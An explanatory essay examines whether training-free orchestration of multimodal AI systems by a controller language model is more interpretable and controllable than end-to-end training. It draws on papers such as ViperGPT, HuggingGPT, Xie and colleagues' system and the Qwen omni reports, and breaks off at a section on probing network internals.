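# Does training-free orchestration by a controller language model make multimodal systems more interpretable and controllable than end-to-end training?

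## Two ways to build a multimodal assistant, and what interpretable and controllable mean

A multimodal assistant is a program that accepts several kinds of input, usually text, images, video and speech, and replies in text or speech. Almost all such assistants have a large language model at the centre, and there are two main ways to extend that model beyond text. One is to train a single model on text, images and sound until it can answer from all of them directly, which gives an end-to-end model. The other is to use existing models without further training and make a language model the controller, which decides which other models to call for each request. The system then combines their outputs into an answer. This arrangement is usually called orchestration, and the models under the controller are its experts.

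Orchestration clearly saves a great deal of training. Its supporters also claim that engineers and operators can understand and steer such a system more easily. In *Training-Free Multimodal Large Language Model Orchestration*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe their system as an "interpretable, modular, and extensible" alternative to joint training and list controllability among its aims. Neither "interpretable" nor "controllable" has one agreed meaning, so the claim must be broken into more specific claims before evidence can test it.

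### A spoken question through each design

Suppose a traveller photographs the departure board in a railway station and asks aloud which platform the Leeds train leaves from.

In Xie and colleagues' system, a detector first cuts the microphone stream into stretches of speech, and a recogniser turns each stretch into text. System code gives the photograph an evidence key, an identifier that includes a checksum of the exact data, and withholds the image itself from the controller. The controller, a 14-billion-parameter language model, receives the question as text, the key, and a condensed list of results from earlier turns. It replies with a control token, a fixed code word that in this case means the answer requires vision.

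A router takes over from there. It is ordinary program code: it checks that the token is on the permitted list, then looks for a stored description under the photograph's key. On a first question there is none, so the router sends the photograph to a vision expert, which returns a description in words, perhaps a list of trains with their times and platforms. A text generator writes the reply from the question and that description, without ever receiving the photograph. Speech synthesis then reads the reply out in short chunks. Meanwhile the system logs the tokens, the calls, any reused descriptions and the outputs, and this log is the routing record. (A cascade is a simpler relative: a fixed chain of models, with no controller choosing the steps.)

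The components in this chain pass only text to one another. If the assistant names the wrong platform, an engineer can open the record and see how the recogniser transcribed "Leeds" and the vision expert's output for the board.

An end-to-end model has no such hand-overs. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that converts the sound into a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each band of pitch over time. A network then turns the spectrogram into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each vector covers about 160 milliseconds, so a three-second question becomes roughly nineteen vectors. Another network converts the photograph in the same way. All the vectors enter one sequence, and a large component named the Thinker writes the reply from it. Another component, the Talker, produces the voice from the Thinker's text and internal vectors, which lets it fit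 loudness and emotion to the conversation.

The model doesn't produce a transcript of the question or a description of the board unless someone asks for one. The Thinker's reply can be read before the Talker speaks it, but by then the model has already chosen a platform. However, the vectors can carry information that a transcript leaves out, such as a worried tone or a background announcement.

An encoder is a network that turns raw sound or pixels into vectors. The Qwen audio encoder, for example, learned from 40 million hours of audio paired with text from an earlier speech recogniser. A language model cannot use these vectors without training. An adapter is a much smaller component that converts them into a form the language model can take in. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a first training stage in which the developers froze both the vision encoder and the language model and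 trained only a light linear adapter between them.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on narrower data, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Joint training uses data from several modalities in the same run, so the model has to stay good at all of them. *OmniVinci* (2025) adopted joint training because fine-tuning its audio encoder and language model together on audio tasks had made the model worse at visual ones.

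### Separate parts and trained joints

The comparison so far treats two choices as one. The first is whether the assistant consists of separate models that exchange text or a single model that passes vectors internally. The second is whether anyone trains the connection between the parts.

Xie and colleagues use "training-free" to mean only that nobody trained the controller, the routing, the memory or the interaction manager to join the parts. The experts had already been trained extensively, and the vision experts are models that learned to handle images and text together.

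An engineer can make the two choices independently. In *Orchestra-o1*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a main agent hands sub-tasks to other agents equipped with tools for images, audio, video, web search and code. They ran it with OpenAI's GPT-5, unmodified, as the main agent. They also trained a small main agent, Orchestra-o1-8B, using reinforcement learning that rewards good delegation decisions. Both versions keep the parts separate, but only the second uses a main agent trained specifically to delegate within the system.

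A single model whose parts were joined without training is harder to find. The nearest candidate is model merging, which *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?* (2025) examines. Researchers combine the weights of models that share an architecture but were trained differently, and they use the resulting single model without further training. Merging fits only partly, because the original models were first fine-tuned for their own modalities, and because it is more a research technique than a way to build assistants people talk to.

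| | Nobody trains the joint | Someone trains the joint |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate models that exchange text** | The system of Xie and colleagues | Orchestra-o1-8B with its sub-agents, from Zhang and colleagues |
| **One model that passes vectors** | Merged models, as in *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?* (partial fit) | Qwen3.5-Omni, from the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* |

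Real systems can also combine the two approaches. *Training-Free Speech-Centric Omni Understanding with Frozen VLMs* (2026) takes a model already trained on images and text, leaves its weights unchanged, and passes speech to it as language, so only the connection to vision is trained. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) presents its end-to-end model as suitable for either the main agent or a specialised sub-agent, so an end-to-end model can also serve as an expert within an orchestrated system.

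Comparing the system of Xie and colleagues with Qwen3.5-Omni therefore changes two things at once: whether the hand-overs use text and whether the system is trained end to end. If engineers understood the orchestrated system better, the reason might be the text at the hand-overs and have little to do with the absence of training. This seems likely for the routing record in particular, because a fine-tuned controller that writes the same tokens to the same router leaves the same kind of log. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned such a controller as a baseline. Training might still change how well the log matches the real causes of the answer, but that is a separate property.

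### Interpretability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) examined how researchers used the word "interpretability" and concluded that it covered several distinct ideas, so any claim of interpretability needs a definition to be meaningful. Some of those ideas concern transparency, or how the model works. The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Nothing in the table comes close, since the controller alone in Xie and colleagues' system has 14 billion parameters. A looser idea is decomposability, meaning that each part has an intuitive explanation. Orchestration is decomposable at the level of whole models ("this one transcribes speech"), but not at the level of the parts inside them.

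Lipton distinguishes transparency from post-hoc explanation, which comes after the model's output and may be useful without showing how the model works. If an end-to-end model names a platform and then explains its answer, that explanation is post-hoc. Lipton warns that such explanations can be plausible but misleading.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". This definition is loose, but they also describe experiments that would make it concrete, and they ask that the type of evaluation match the claim. This literature yields four testable properties for a multimodal assistant.

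A readable record is the easiest property to establish. It lets a person see which parts ran, in what order, and what each returned. Orchestration provides this record by construction, and it is useful in the station example.

Faithfulness is a stricter requirement. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The record may show that the vision expert reported platform 9 and that the assistant then said platform 9. This is a plausible explanation of the answer, but it is faithful only if the report produced the answer, which a log of what happened in what order cannot establish by itself.

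Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judges cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs verification. Their example is attention mechanisms, the parts of a network that weight some inputs above others, which researchers considered inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on this. The warning applies to orchestration, because the argument that it is interpretable rests mostly on the layout of the system. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will ever be strictly faithful, so they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

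Another test of interpretability is whether a person can predict what the system will do. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest forward simulation, in which people receive an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation they also see the output, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. A routing record may be of limited help here because it is what Doshi-Velez and Kim call a local explanation, which gives the reasons for one decision, rather than a global one, which describes general patterns. An engineer who reads how the assistant handled one departure board cannot tell from that record when it will skip the vision expert on the next.

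The last of the four is a person's ability to find the faulty part. Doshi-Velez and Kim name better identification of errors as one way to judge an explanation in real use. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* and want interpretability to identify the root causes of unwanted behaviour, through claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Suppose the traveller hears "platform 6" when the board shows 9. The recogniser may have transcribed the city incorrectly, the vision expert may have misread the digit, or the generator may have used the wrong row from a correct list. Separate parts look most promising for this kind of diagnosis, and the test is whether engineers with the record find the faulty part more often, or faster, than engineers without it.

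Explanations can help users even when they are all false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in the input as its supposed reasons. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions as a result, although none of the highlights showed the system's actual reasons. A study that measured only how well people did with the system would not detect that the explanations were false.

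### Controllability

Finding a fault is of limited use to someone who cannot act on it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) treats the powers to review and to intervene as inseparable. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) likewise describes human controllability as the capacity to direct, oversee, intervene in and override what an AI system does.

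ISO/IEC's international standard *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) gives a more technical definition. It defines controllability as the property that lets an outside agent, here called the operator, intervene in a system's functioning. (The standard calls this agent the "controller", which could be confused with the language model that picks the experts.) The system must represent its state to the operator, and it must accept and carry out the operator's instructions. A routing record helps meet the first condition but not the second.

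Herrmann sorts interventions by how much they demand of the user. The least demanding is to stop a process and let it resume. In increasing order of demand, a person can also take over for a while, reject or modify the decision in the current case, change data, thresholds or rules, or influence several connected processes while watching for side effects. In one of Herrmann's examples, a maintenance system tells a plant operator to replace a pump. The operator can ignore the alert, or raise the threshold for pressure fluctuations and check whether earlier, correct alerts would still have appeared. Controllability in multimodal assistants can reasonably be divided into five abilities in a similar way.

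One form of control is choosing which part of the system runs. An operator of an orchestrated system could send every photograph of printed text to a component that specializes in reading text, but a single model has no separate parts to choose among.

Both designs, however, can offer a way to stop the assistant. When a stop command arrives, the system of Xie and colleagues cancels pending speech jobs, empties the playback buffer, and cancels expert calls that its settings mark as cancellable. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes a model that learned to recognise when a speaker means to interrupt. An operator can also shut down either system from outside without understanding how it works.

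A person can correct an intermediate result only if they can read and change it. The chain has two obvious results of this kind, the transcript and the description of the board. An operator who replaced a misread 6 with a 9 would expect the generator to use the new number. The single model's equivalent is a set of vectors, which nobody can edit by hand in that way.

Whether developers can enforce a rule depends largely on what the rule is about. Router code can guarantee that the controller calls only permitted experts, but not that the platform number is right, because that depends on the vision expert and the generator. In an end-to-end model, developers usually have to put even the first kind of rule into the instructions or the training data, and can then only measure how often the model follows it.

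Changing behaviour without side effects is probably the hardest of the five. ISO/IEC counts side effects as part of the cost of control. The loss of visual skill in *OmniVinci* after audio fine-tuning is a clear case in a trained model, but systems built from separate parts can have side effects too. Xie and colleagues' system reuses a stored description whenever the same photograph comes up again, so an operator who edits that description to fix one answer also changes the material for every later answer about the photograph, and any mistake in the edit persists.

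A system can thus do well on one property and badly on another, whether the two are on the same list or different lists. An orchestrated assistant might keep a complete record that lets an engineer trace every wrong platform number to a misread digit, but write that record only after the traveller has heard the answer. An end-to-end model might stop speaking as soon as someone interrupts it, even though nobody, including its developers, can explain why it chose platform 6.

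## The case for a controller that routes to ready-made models

Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) made the boldest case for orchestration in *ViperGPT*, more than two years before the system of Xie and colleagues. They wrote that end-to-end models produce "fundamentally uninterpretable decisions", because nobody can audit the result of each step to find what went wrong. In their own system, a language model writes a short program for every question, and they wrote that this approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction".

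In one example, a user supplies a photograph of children and muffins and asks how many muffins each child can have for the split to be fair. Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on code, receives the question and a list of available functions, but not the photograph. It writes a few lines of Python that find the muffins and the children, count both and divide. The ordinary Python interpreter runs these lines and calls a ready-made object detector for the two searches. The detector finds eight muffins and two children, so the program returns 4.

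A user who doubts the answer can read the program and check both counts against the photograph. The interpreter computed the 4 from only the 8 and the 2, so Surís and colleagues call the intermediate values "a fully faithful interpretation" of how the system reached its answer. If they are right, Jacovi and Goldberg's worry about plausible but false explanations doesn't apply, since the explanation and the computation are the same thing.

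Surís and colleagues also argue for avoiding training by pointing to neural module networks, an earlier approach in which small networks with jobs such as "find" or "compare" are arranged differently for each question and trained together. They note that this joint training often failed to produce the intended division of labour. The training rewards correct final answers, so a module named "find" can do something else as long as the answers are right, and its name then misleads anyone inspecting the system. A ready-made detector, by contrast, is trained before it is connected to the other parts, and connecting it doesn't change what it does.

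I think this is the best reason on offer for linking "training-free" to "interpretable", and it has a clear limit.

It applies only when training changes the experts. A developer who trains the controller alone, as Zhang and colleagues did with Orchestra-o1-8B, leaves every expert's role unchanged.

The guarantee of faithfulness also covers less than its wording suggests. It covers the path from the intermediate values to the answer, but not why Codex wrote that program or how the detector arrived at eight. Many of the programs also don't end in a division. In another example, a user shows a picture of two cars and asks what the founder of one brand would say to the founder of the other. The last line of that program sends the question to GPT-3, which is as hard to follow as any end-to-end model.

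### Claims and tests in the early systems

The idea that passing text between models makes a system legible goes back at least to *Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022), which connected ready-made models through language alone. To caption a picture, the system first uses a vision-language model to pick the most likely places, objects and number of people from fixed lists. A language model turns those words into several candidate captions, and the vision-language model ranks them against the picture. The researchers scripted the steps for each task by hand, so the system is closer to a cascade than to orchestration. Their claim about interpretability is a single remark, in a closing discussion of broader impacts, that such systems offer "an interpretable window, through language" into their behaviour, even for non-experts. The main experiments measure captioning and matching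 videos to descriptions, and do not test that claim.

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) uses a language model to choose the steps. Its system, VISPROG, gives GPT-3 example instructions paired with hand-written programs. GPT-3 then writes a program for a new instruction, using a set of 20 modules and without access to the image. Each module produces a visual summary of its input and output, and the system joins these into a "visual rationale", a page on which a user can follow the image from step to step. Gupta and Kembhavi call the system "highly interpretable" because a user can check the program's logic, inspect the intermediate results, diagnose errors and intervene.

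ViperGPT followed in March 2023. In the same month, *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) extended the arrangement to speech, text and video. It uses ChatGPT as the controller and the models on Hugging Face, a public repository, as the experts. ChatGPT first breaks a request into a list of tasks, each with its type, its inputs and the earlier tasks it depends on. For each task, it reads the descriptions of the most downloaded models of the right type, chooses one and gives a written reason. The system runs the chosen models, and ChatGPT writes the reply from their results.

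All of this is readable, but Shen and colleagues instead stress their system's range and flexibility. They use the phrase "interpretable steps" to describe Visual Programming and ViperGPT.

Most of the experiments in these papers measured whether the systems got tasks right. The table compares some of the results with those of models trained on the same tasks.

| Source | Task | Modular system, no task training | Model trained on the task |
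|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Captions for 100 photographs (CIDEr, a score for similarity to human captions) | 44.5 | 152.4 |
| Gupta and Kembhavi | Judging statements about pairs of images | 62.4% | 76.3% |
| Surís and colleagues | Locating the object that a phrase describes (RefCOCO) | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Surís and colleagues | Questions about events in videos (NExT-QA) | 60.0% | 63.1% |

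The modular systems trailed the trained ones by varying margins, but they often beat earlier methods that also used no task training. On RefCOCO, for instance, the best of those earlier methods had reached 58.6%. Surís and colleagues conclude that interpretability "aids performance rather than hindering it". The scores show that a modular system can perform well, but they aren't evidence that anyone understood it, because no one had to understand the system for it to get those scores.

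Gupta and Kembhavi read the rationales their system produced for about 100 samples of each task and sorted the errors by cause. On questions that require multi-step reasoning about an image, incorrect programs were the most common cause, affecting 16% of samples. On the task involving pairs of images, they estimated that a better question-answering module could raise performance by up to 24%. Supporters of orchestration promise this ability to diagnose faulty parts, although Gupta and Kembhavi had built the system they were diagnosing.

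They then tested whether a rationale helps users reword an instruction that failed. For example, a user who saw that the system had looked up "CEO of IBM" might ask for the "most recent CEO of IBM" instead. Rewording raised the F1 score, which combines the share of correct labels with the share of objects found, from 63.7 to 75.7 on 100 instructions to find and name things in pictures. It raised accuracy from 59.8% to 66.4% on 107 image-editing instructions.

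These gains are substantial, and they are the closest thing to evidence in the early work that the intermediate steps are useful to people. But there was no comparison with users who saw only the wrong result and tried again. Someone who got the name of a former chief executive might well add "most recent" without seeing any rationale.

The other experiment, by Surís and colleagues, measures the causal effect of each module. They disabled one module at a time by replacing its output with an uninformative default (the "find" function, for example, could always return the whole image) and ran the same programs again. They couldn't easily check each module's output because nobody had labelled the correct intermediate results, and comparing programs that use a module with programs that don't would mislead because the questions might differ in difficulty. On RefCOCO, perception modules and ordinary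 Python operations were about equally important. This is good evidence that the modules contribute to the answers on average, but it doesn't establish that the trace for a particular question shows the real reasons for that answer.

To evaluate the controller, Shen and colleagues had three human experts judge how the system handled 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as the controller, 91% of the plans could run and 78% made sense for the request, but only 63% of the requests ended in a result that satisfied them. They list instability as a limitation and attribute it to language models being "usually uncontrollable". A controller may not follow its instructions or may make a wrong prediction, and the program around it then fails. A readable plan may help an engineer notice such a failure afterwards, but it does not prevent it.

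### From a request to a routing decision

Xie and colleagues released the first version of their paper in August 2025, and ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted a revised version for 2026. They were motivated more by the burden of training than by interpretability. They cite HumanOmni, a jointly trained model whose developers collected 2.4 million video clips and 14 million instruction examples, and they argue that changing the base model or adding a modality generally requires retraining.

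Their design also addresses the problem that Shen and colleagues reported. The controller chooses from a short list of code words instead of writing a program or a plan with many steps, and ordinary code does most of the rest.

The process starts with the evidence key, which includes a checksum, so a photograph with even one altered pixel should get a different key. In August 2025, each memory entry instead had a random identifier, and a retrieval function picked whatever was most relevant to the question. Exact keys make the system easier to check later, because an engineer can establish which photograph a stored description belongs to without judging whether a search found the right one.

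The controller then replies with a control token. The August 2025 paper lists these (without the square brackets that surround them in the original):

| Control token | Effect |
|---|---|
| S.need_vision | Starts visual processing, such as detecting objects |
| S.need_reasoning | Calls a component for logical and causal reasoning |
| S.speak | Produces a spoken reply |
| S.listen | Keeps listening for further input |
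| S.stop | Ends the current process at once and frees its resources |
| S.need_ plus another name | Leaves room for experts that developers add later |

The last row makes the vocabulary extensible, but the vocabulary contains only the tokens that developers have registered so far. In the August 2025 design, a separate piece of code, the prompt composer, keeps this register, with a tag and a plain-language instruction for each expert. The composer also roughly classifies the user's question by the modalities it is likely to involve, and assembles the controller's instructions accordingly. Some of the routing judgement therefore happens before the controller produces any output, so an auditor who wanted to know why the controller chose vision would need to see those instructions as well as the token.

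Next the router checks the decision. In August 2025 the controller's prompt included a warning that the system would reject replies in any other format. The 2026 abstract by Xie and colleagues describes the routing as "protocol-constrained", and in that version the router also has a fallback for output that fails its check. Because the router checks only the format, it will accept S.speak as a reply to a question that can't be answered without the photograph.

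A closed list makes the controller's record easier to check than ViperGPT's unrestricted Python, because an engineer can write down in advance every decision the controller can make. But each decision reveals less about the reasons behind it. ViperGPT's muffin program sets out a method, with two searches, two counts and a division, and a reader can object to any of these steps. In Xie and colleagues' system, S.need_vision shows only that the controller requested vision.

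### Reading a stored result or calling an expert

The router's choice between a stored description and a new call follows a simple rule. Let x be the input, k its evidence key, M the memory and E the expert. The description d that the system uses is then:

> d = M(k), if the memory already holds a result for k
>
> d = E(x), otherwise

After calling the expert, the system stores the output E(x) under the key k. Reusing this output saves time and removes a source of variation, because two questions about the same photograph draw on the same description.

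An example in the August 2025 paper shows how an assistant can reuse an expert's output. A user shows the assistant a picture of a garden and asks which flowers are blooming. The controller calls the vision expert, which identifies the flowers, and the assistant begins to reply that it can see several roses and tulips. When the user then asks how many roses there are, the assistant answers from the stored visual information that there are three red ones, without running the vision expert again.

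That answer depends on what the expert produced for a different question. "Several roses" would not support a count of three, so the stored result must have contained more detail than the spoken reply. If it hadn't, the system would have had to call the expert again or guess. If the log marked the result as reused, an engineer could at least trace it to the earlier call.

The two versions use different components to write the reply. In the August 2025 version, the controller output both control tokens and the ordinary words of the response, and the system then replaced the control tokens with the experts' findings. Because one model made the routing decision and also supplied words for the answer, it is hard to tell what it had determined before the expert returned its findings. The 2026 version uses a separate text generator to write the reply. An engineer can now examine the decision to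 use vision on its own, and can see which text the generator received before it wrote anything, but can't tell from this whether the generator relied on that text. The generator is a language model, so its reply need not follow from the description the way the 4 follows from dividing the 8 by the 2. ViperGPT's argument for faithfulness by construction therefore doesn't apply to this last step.

### What enters memory, and what an interruption cancels

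Later answers draw on memory, so the system needs commit rules that determine what it writes there and when. In the August 2025 algorithm, if the controller emits S.stop, the system stores the user's words with a flag for the interruption and ends the turn. If the controller emits S.listen, the system stores the words with a note that the rest is still to come. The system stores the question together with the experts' results and the reply only when a turn runs to completion. An unfinished question therefore stays marked as unfinished, and the system shouldn't treat it as complete in a later turn.

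The memory has to stay limited because the controller can process only so much text. The August 2025 system compresses it, keeping entries according to their relevance, their recency, how often users ask about them and how many modalities they cover. An old description of a picture might shrink to a sentence recording that the user asked about a warning sign that read "Danger Ahead". Either fixed rules or a small language model can do the compression. Compression complicates audits because the controller bases its decisions on the compressed text. To reconstruct a decision from late in a long conversation, an auditor needs the memory as it stood at that turn, since the original descriptions may contain details that the controller no longer had.

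In the garden example, the user also interrupts the assistant to ask about the roses, but breaks off after "How many roses". The controller emits S.stop, and the system clears the queue of speech waiting to play. Since the question is incomplete, the controller also emits S.listen, and the assistant waits for the rest. In the 2026 version, an interruption can cancel expert calls too, so that experts don't keep running for an abandoned reply.

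### The scores in 2025 and 2026

The August 2025 experiments used Qwen2.5-14B as the controller and mainly Qwen2.5-VL models as vision experts, in sizes of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. About 60% of the calls went to the 32-billion-parameter model. The Qwen team has since released newer end-to-end models, including Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.8-Omni, so the results are best read as describing the models available at the time.

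Xie and colleagues reported 88.54% on MMBench-EN, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, and 69.37% on MMStar, whose questions are designed to require the image. Both scores were well above those of Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter end-to-end model. Comparing them with the scores of the largest vision expert working alone is more informative.

| Test | Orchestrated system | Qwen2.5-VL-72B alone | Qwen2.5-Omni |
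|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench-EN | 88.54 | 86.61 | 81.80 |
| MMStar | 69.37 | 68.22 | 64.0 |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | 65.58 | 65.74 | 64.30 |

On MMBench-EN, the orchestrated system led Qwen2.5-Omni by 6.74 points, of which the expert alone accounts for 4.81. Orchestration added about two points there, about one on MMStar and none on Video-MME. This still counts in favour of the approach, because the controller could send many requests to smaller experts and match or slightly beat the largest. But the comparison isn't a fair test of orchestration against joint training. A fair test would give both systems the same underlying language model, whereas here the experts were up to ten times the size of the end-to-end model.

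The 2026 version includes WorldSense, a test built from videos in which the sound and the picture both matter. The orchestrated system scored 44.1 on it, against 45.4 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The gap is small, but here it favors the end-to-end model, which has the advantage of taking in both signals directly.

The August 2025 abstract reports improvements of "up to 7.8%" over jointly trained approaches, but that number comes from adding speech transcripts to LLaVA-Video, a vision model, which raised its Video-MME score from 68.6% to 76.4%. The baseline was the same model without transcripts, so the experiment shows that transcripts help with videos that contain speech. Zeng and colleagues found much the same in 2022. On videos with long transcripts, their system ranked the correct description first in 54.9% of cases, compared with 41.5% for a method that used only the pictures.

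The abstract also announced a 10.3% reduction in latency. This was for speech synthesis alone, where splitting the text into batches and processing them in parallel cut the average time from 0.204 to 0.183 seconds. A saving of about two hundredths of a second is hard to notice in a complete response, which took 3.2 seconds. (The same table gives 6.0 seconds for Qwen2.5-Omni and 1.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.)

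### From "interpretability" to "auditable routing"

The August 2025 abstract also claimed "significantly enhanced interpretability", which it attributed to the explicit orchestration process. The experiments section listed the pipeline's transparency and explainability as one of three advantages that the experiments would validate. The paper's five numbered findings cover combining specialised models, sharing memory, adding text from speech, choosing experts by task and speeding up speech synthesis, but none concerns transparency. No participant read a routing record, predicted a decision or looked for a fault, and no experiment checked whether the record matched the causes of an answer. The support for the claim was the design itself, which the caption to the system diagram described as transparent and therefore interpretable.

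In the 2026 abstract, Xie and colleagues drop that wording and claim "auditable routing", which is narrower and much easier to defend. With a closed list of tokens, a router that enforces it and a log, an auditor can establish that the controller requested vision and that the router then called the vision expert or reused an earlier result. The auditor doesn't need to understand why the controller made the request. The revised paper also includes tests of interruptions, whether routing output is valid and whether experts can be replaced. These tests suit a claim about an orderly protocol better than the August experiments did.

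The change is incomplete. The lay summary on the conference's page promotes low cost and room for expansion and doesn't mention interpretability, but the paper's introduction still uses the word "interpretable".

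## The case for training: one joint model, or a trained controller

ChatGPT's first voice feature was a cascade of three models, a design OpenAI moved away from in 2024. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) explains that one model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered the transcript, and a third model converted the answer to speech. Users waited an average of 2.8 seconds for a reply from GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds for one from GPT-4. GPT-4 received only words, so it couldn't directly observe tone, multiple speakers or background noise, and its replies couldn't include laughter or singing.

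OpenAI's solution was GPT-4o, a single network for text, images and sound, which replied to speech in 320 milliseconds on average. GPT-4o was also a newer and faster language model, so we can't tell how much of the speedup came from removing the hand-offs between models. The loss of tone is better evidence against the cascade, because a plain transcript omits tone however good the models on either side are.

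Some researchers who favour training want a single model, while others keep the separate parts and train the controller to use them better. The two approaches need to be considered separately because they give an engineer very different things to inspect.

### Building one model for every modality

*Qwen3.8-Omni*, from September 2026, gives a fairly complete description of how a current omni-modal model is trained. The developers start with a finished language model and add encoders for images, general sound and spatial sound, which includes cues about where a noise comes from. They first keep the language model's weights fixed and train each encoder separately to produce vectors that the language model can use. Then they unfreeze all the weights and train the whole model on about 2.5 trillion tokens, the small units of data a model processes. These include 1.1 trillion tokens of text, 0.7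 trillion of sound, 0.35 trillion of images, and about 0.45 trillion of video with or without sound. In two further stages, they train the model to pick out the relevant parts of very long inputs.

The order and mixture of training data matter because training on a new modality can damage older skills, as *OmniVinci* reports. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, text now makes up more than two fifths of the tokens at this stage, up from less than a quarter in the previous generation. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes another precaution, adding modalities gradually over seven stages.

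After this, the Qwen Team trains several copies of the base model as specialists in areas such as coding, vision, audio and tool use. The specialists generate worked examples, and one student model learns from all of them. Reinforcement learning then rewards the student for correct answers and for behaving consistently whether a request is text or speech. So this end-to-end model also draws on experts, but only during training, and the user's request never passes between them.

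The student kept its skill with text. It scored 63.3 on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, while Qwen3.8-Flash, a sibling without the audio training, scored 62.5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the student scored 91.0 and Qwen3.8-Flash scored 91.7. Joint training needn't weaken the underlying language model, at least for a laboratory with the resources for this much of it.

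The Qwen Team's main argument against cascades concerns meetings, where people interrupt and talk over one another. A conventional cascade recognises the words, aligns them with the recording, and then works out who spoke, so errors at each step carry into the next. Qwen3.8-Omni does all of this in one model and can use the picture to identify a speaker. On AliMeeting, a set of recorded meetings, its error rate for who spoke when was 3.4%, and its word error rate, which also penalises words credited to the wrong person, was 17.2%. The corresponding rates were 88.1% and 89.6% for its predecessor, and 72.6% and 53.1% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

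The improvement is very large, but the comparison doesn't include a cascade. The predecessor was also an end-to-end model and failed almost completely, so removing the hand-offs isn't enough on its own. Much more effective training for this task better explains the improvement.

### Listening and speaking at the same time

A single model doesn't automatically converse the way people do. *DuplexOmni* (2026) notes that most omni-modal models still collect a whole request, process it and then reply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in the company's earlier single-model voice mode. It waited for silence before replying, so it could mistake a pause for the end of a turn and interrupt.

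GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak simultaneously. An earlier speech model, Moshi, did this by treating the user's speech and the assistant's speech as parallel streams, so it didn't need explicit boundaries between turns, according to *Wan-Streamer v0.1* (2026). Many times per second, GPT-Live chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It can say "mhmm" while the user is talking, or stay quiet while the user thinks. Xie and colleagues' system has to approximate this behavior with a speech detector and control tokens such as S.listen and S.stop.

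OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) gives fewer hand-offs as a central reason for developers to switch to GPT-Live-1. Each hand-off adds delay and can lose timing or context. GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, which tests pauses, turn-taking and interruptions. But *DIVE* (2026) also classes the GPT-Realtime series as end-to-end, so this result is evidence for continuous listening and provides little evidence about cascades. The direct evidence on cascades comes from customers, one of whom reported that replacing a cascade had removed 23,000 lines of code.

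Tight integration makes it hard to improve one component in isolation, a problem *TASTE2* (2026) identifies in Moshi. OpenAI responded by separating conversation from harder work. GPT-Live handles the conversation and delegates searches and difficult reasoning to a text model, initially GPT-5.5. Developers who use the later interface can choose GPT-6 Astra or another company's model for that role. OpenAI had replaced a chain of three models with one, but it now uses two, with the end-to-end model acting as a controller. An application can log what GPT-Live sends to the second model and what comes back, much as an orchestrated system does.

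The conversation is harder to audit than in the old cascade, where the transcript was the language model's actual input and a misheard word in it could explain a wrong reply. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how GPT-Live's voice model works on continuous sound, while a server separately divides the exchange into messages for the chat window, the analytics and parts of the safety infrastructure. The server infers who is speaking from partial transcripts and timing, and it can revise the newest message until its confidence is high enough to store a final version.

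The voice model didn't work from the stored transcript, however accurate it may be. If the traveller at the station is told the wrong platform, an engineer can't conclude from a transcript that correctly contains "Leeds" that the voice model recognised the city.

Long videos are another reason for end-to-end models to delegate, because processing every frame takes a lot of compute. The Qwen Team compared Qwen3.8-Omni taking in a whole video at once with the same model using tools to fetch the segments it needed. Using tools raised accuracy from 63.3% to 73.6% on LVOmniBench, a test with long videos, and cut the tokens used per question by about 46% on OmniVideoBench, another video test. Even an end-to-end model leaves a list of the segments it retrieved when it is run this way.

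### Looking inside the network and steering it

Supporters of end-to-end training argue that it can also aid interpretability. If one network does all the work, everything that influences the answer is in that network, and researchers with access to the weights can look for it. They can train a probe, a small classifier that tests whether the internal vectors contain particular information, such as the speaker's mood. They can look for features, patterns in the vectors that correspond to recognisable concepts. They can also change the vectors and see whether the answer changes.

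That last method can show that something inside the model affected the answer, which a routing record can't do by itself.

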